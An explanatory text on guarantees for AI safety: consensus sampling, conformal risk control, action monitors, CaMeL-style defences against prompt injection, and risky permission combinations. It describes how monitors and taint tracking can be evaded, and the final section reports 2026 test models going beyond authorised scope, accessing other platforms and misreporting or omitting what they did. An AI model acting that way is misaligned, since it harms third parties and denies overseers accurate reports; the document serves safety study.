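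For example, the program might use three models, two of which are safe. The third gives a harmful text a probability of 0.9, and the safe ones each give it a probability of one in a million. The program draws this text in about 30 per cent of rounds, but accepts it about once in 300,000 draws. The probability that it returns the text in any one round is therefore one in a million, the same as for a safe model.

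The same holds for every text. The probability of drawing a text is the average over all n models, and multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest. This can't be more than the average over the s safe models, whichever they are. Adding up all unsafe texts over R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

where the risk is the probability of an unsafe output. The bound holds for each prompt and for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to write one down. But it is only as good as the safest models. If all of them give a dangerous answer to some prompt, so does the system.

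The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance that one round produces an answer. Z depends on the safe models' *overlap*, which is how much probability they give to the same texts. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35 per cent for 10 rounds and 1 per cent for 44, but running 44 rounds also raises the bound on the risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

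For long texts, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose two safe models write texts by choosing between the same two words at each position. One gives the words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Their overlap is 80 per cent for one word, 53 per cent for ten words and 0.4 per cent for 200. If the third model never writes these texts, the program needs about 2,100 rounds to answer 99 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for yes/no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

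In the main experiment, three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one source hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it never abstained. However, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The experiment confirms that the program works as intended, but doesn't show how often independently developed models would agree.

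The assumption that enough models are safe is also more plausible for some dangers than for others. To get a hidden fault past three models with s = 2, someone would have to tamper with at least two of them. But Kalai and colleagues point out that prompts that make one model break its rules often work on many others. When the models fail together in this way, the bound is of little use.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and identifies models that are unsafe for particular tasks. However, Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models. This factor is large when the overlap is low, and is about 460 in the example with 200 words. A method can do better only if it has further information about which models to trust.

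### Calibrating on past cases

*Conformal risk control* turns a set of labelled past cases into a limit on the average error in new ones. Suppose a company has a program that gives each reply a confidence score, and it wants to send only replies that score above a threshold. People have labelled 999 past replies as acceptable or unacceptable. A case counts as an error, with a loss of 1, if the system would send an unacceptable reply. The company chooses the lowest threshold at which

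(total loss in the n past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. For α = 1 per cent, the threshold may let through nine of the unacceptable replies, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1 per cent. The expected loss in the next case is then at most 1 per cent. The formula treats the next case as if it were certain to be an error, which explains the added 1.

The proof, which *CARE* (2026) states for a system that checks medical summaries, requires no knowledge of the model, but the cases must be *exchangeable*. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that shuffling the past cases and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new case is then no more likely than any other to be one of the bad ones. The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss and that the strictest threshold meet the target. The company's system satisfies these two threshold conditions,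 since its strictest threshold sends nothing.

The 1 per cent is a share of all requests, including those the system doesn't answer. If it answered only 2 per cent of requests, half of its answers could be unacceptable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore considers a limit on the error among the answers the system gives. Very low targets need many labelled cases. Even if the chosen threshold lets no unacceptable answer through, the formula requires at least 99 for a target of 1 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million.

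*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the method to keep a safety measure within a limit while balancing it against another goal. The method suits a service whose users change little from week to week. An attacker breaks the exchangeability assumption by choosing prompts unlike the past ones. An agent can break it too, because each of its steps depends on the last. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a small agent that passes difficult steps to a larger model. It notes that a conformal guarantee would require exchangeability across those steps, and it doesn't claim one.

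### Stopping actions instead of judging text

An agent acts through *tools*, which are programs it can call to take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. The developer can also enforce a rule at this point, using a *monitor* that inspects each action before it takes effect and can stop the agent.

A monitor is exact if it stops every violation and nothing else. Amer and colleagues consider rules about sequences of actions, where once a sequence has broken the rule, every longer sequence that begins with it is also forbidden. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any finite sequence, whether it is forbidden.

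If an algorithm can determine whether a sequence of actions is forbidden, the monitor can apply it to the actions so far plus the next one, and stop the agent if the result is forbidden. Conversely, an exact monitor provides such an algorithm, because one can test a sequence by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time and checking whether the monitor stops it.

A monitor can let the program search for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and stop it if it tries to delete the user's files. Unlike a guard, the monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever attempt the deletion.

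This guarantee holds only if somebody lists the forbidden actions or sequences, and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can reach the network by a route the monitor doesn't watch. Amer and colleagues cite research on side channels, which are unintended routes for information, as a reason to examine these conditions in each system.

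The advantage also disappears if the harm lies in the content of an action. Sending an email is an ordinary operation, and whether the email is fraudulent depends on its text. The monitor must therefore judge the text before the email is sent, which is the same problem a guard has to solve. If the text is a program that a second computer will run, another monitor on that computer can still stop the program's harmful actions.

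Stopping can do damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, stopping it may leave both incomplete. Under the theorem, this is still a success because the agent took no forbidden action. A shield like the one that kept the robot off the stairs avoids such dead ends by checking the later consequences of each action, but it needs a model to predict them.

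### Separating the plan from the data

The simplest limit is to give the agent only what its task requires, since it can't leak a file it never receives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, which restricts the private data available in a conversation, and IsolateGPT, which keeps applications separate. But many tasks require both private data and text from strangers. This creates the risk of *prompt injection*, where the agent follows instructions in an email or web page as if they came from the user.

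CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by splitting the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The *privileged model* reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a date. An interpreter carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short program that allows or denies the call.

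Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the chat.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the address.
3. Send the message.

A hostile post in the chat can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never sees the post. But it can change the address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients blocks the third step. The policy also blocks that step when nobody has tampered with the chat and the address really is Bob's, so a strict policy makes some ordinary requests impossible.

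According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL prevented nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, with comparable task performance. In a system like CaMeL, a value calculated from restricted data inherits the restriction, so an agent can use fewer and fewer of its tools as it works. Newer designs try to preserve more useful work. Instead of stopping the agent outright, *APPA* (2026) uses rules for recovering and continuing. In its tests, utility was between 64.2 and 91 per cent, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 99 per cent confident that at most 0.4 per cent of such attacks succeed. The tests provide little evidence about other kinds of attack, which only proofs can cover, and *APPA* includes proofs of its core guarantees.

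A proof applies to the design, but the software may differ from it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes a gap in how the interpreter tracks data. Suppose a plan sets a value to "yes" if an untrusted message contains a certain word, and to "no" otherwise. The value depends on the message, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) therefore starts from a small formal language with a machine-verified interpreter. An agent written in this language completed realistic banking tasks from AgentDojo, although some kinds of task required weaker protection. The language requires the programmer to state these exceptions explicitly.

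CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, but some rules concern the whole task. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, an agent helping a company's security team may disconnect a computer from the network only with the approval of the staff who handle incidents. If the plan contains no request for approval, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, possibly after hours of work. CaMeLoT checks the plan before the plan runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a *model checker* goes through the possible paths. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan.

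This method can also check that a required action eventually happens, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens. A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot enforce such a rule. CaMeLoT represents a loop as an open choice between continuing and leaving, which keeps the number of states finite. The resulting model includes some paths that the real plan would never take, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan.

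### When permitted actions add up to harm

Each of these systems enforces rules somebody wrote, and those rules can miss a harmful combination of permissions. An agent in a personnel department may need to read the salary file and email people outside the company. Neither permission is a mistake, but together they let the agent send the salaries to a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues that an isolated environment that permits email also permits a plausible-looking email containing confidential data.

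A monitor can enforce a rule about the combination, such as no outside email after reading the salary file. A program can easily decide whether a sequence of actions breaks this rule, so the theorem applies. It is hard to think of every such rule in advance. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and 3.2 million of five, before counting what it writes in each call. Labels on data help because one rule, that salaries may go only to certain readers, covers every route by which they could leave.

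Labels don't help when the harm doesn't depend on where the data goes. The assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop" needs permission to delete files, so each deletion is allowed. The developer could require confirmation after ten deletions. A monitor can enforce that limit exactly, but ten is a guess. It is too low for someone with 3,000 old screenshots, and someone whose desktop holds three important documents could lose them all without being asked to confirm.

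The list of permissions can also be wrong from the start. If it is too short, the agent can't do its job, and people will be tempted to extend it. If a person has to approve every doubtful action, that person must decide what to allow, and is unlikely to read a request carefully after approving 200 harmless ones that day. *APPA* notes that broad lists and compulsory approvals make agents less useful, and that frequent requests for approval lead to fatigue.

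### Models that exceeded their scope in 2026

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems accessed other organisations' platforms online. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

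The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's internal tests. In September 2026, the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users about its work. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero therefore gave no assurance about its successor. By contrast, a system that gives its agent no way to reach the internet keeps that limit when the developer replaces the model.

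OpenAI has since used this kind of limit. Bloomberg reports that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A log kept by the surrounding software would record every action such an agent took, but not a problem that it noticed and left out of its report.
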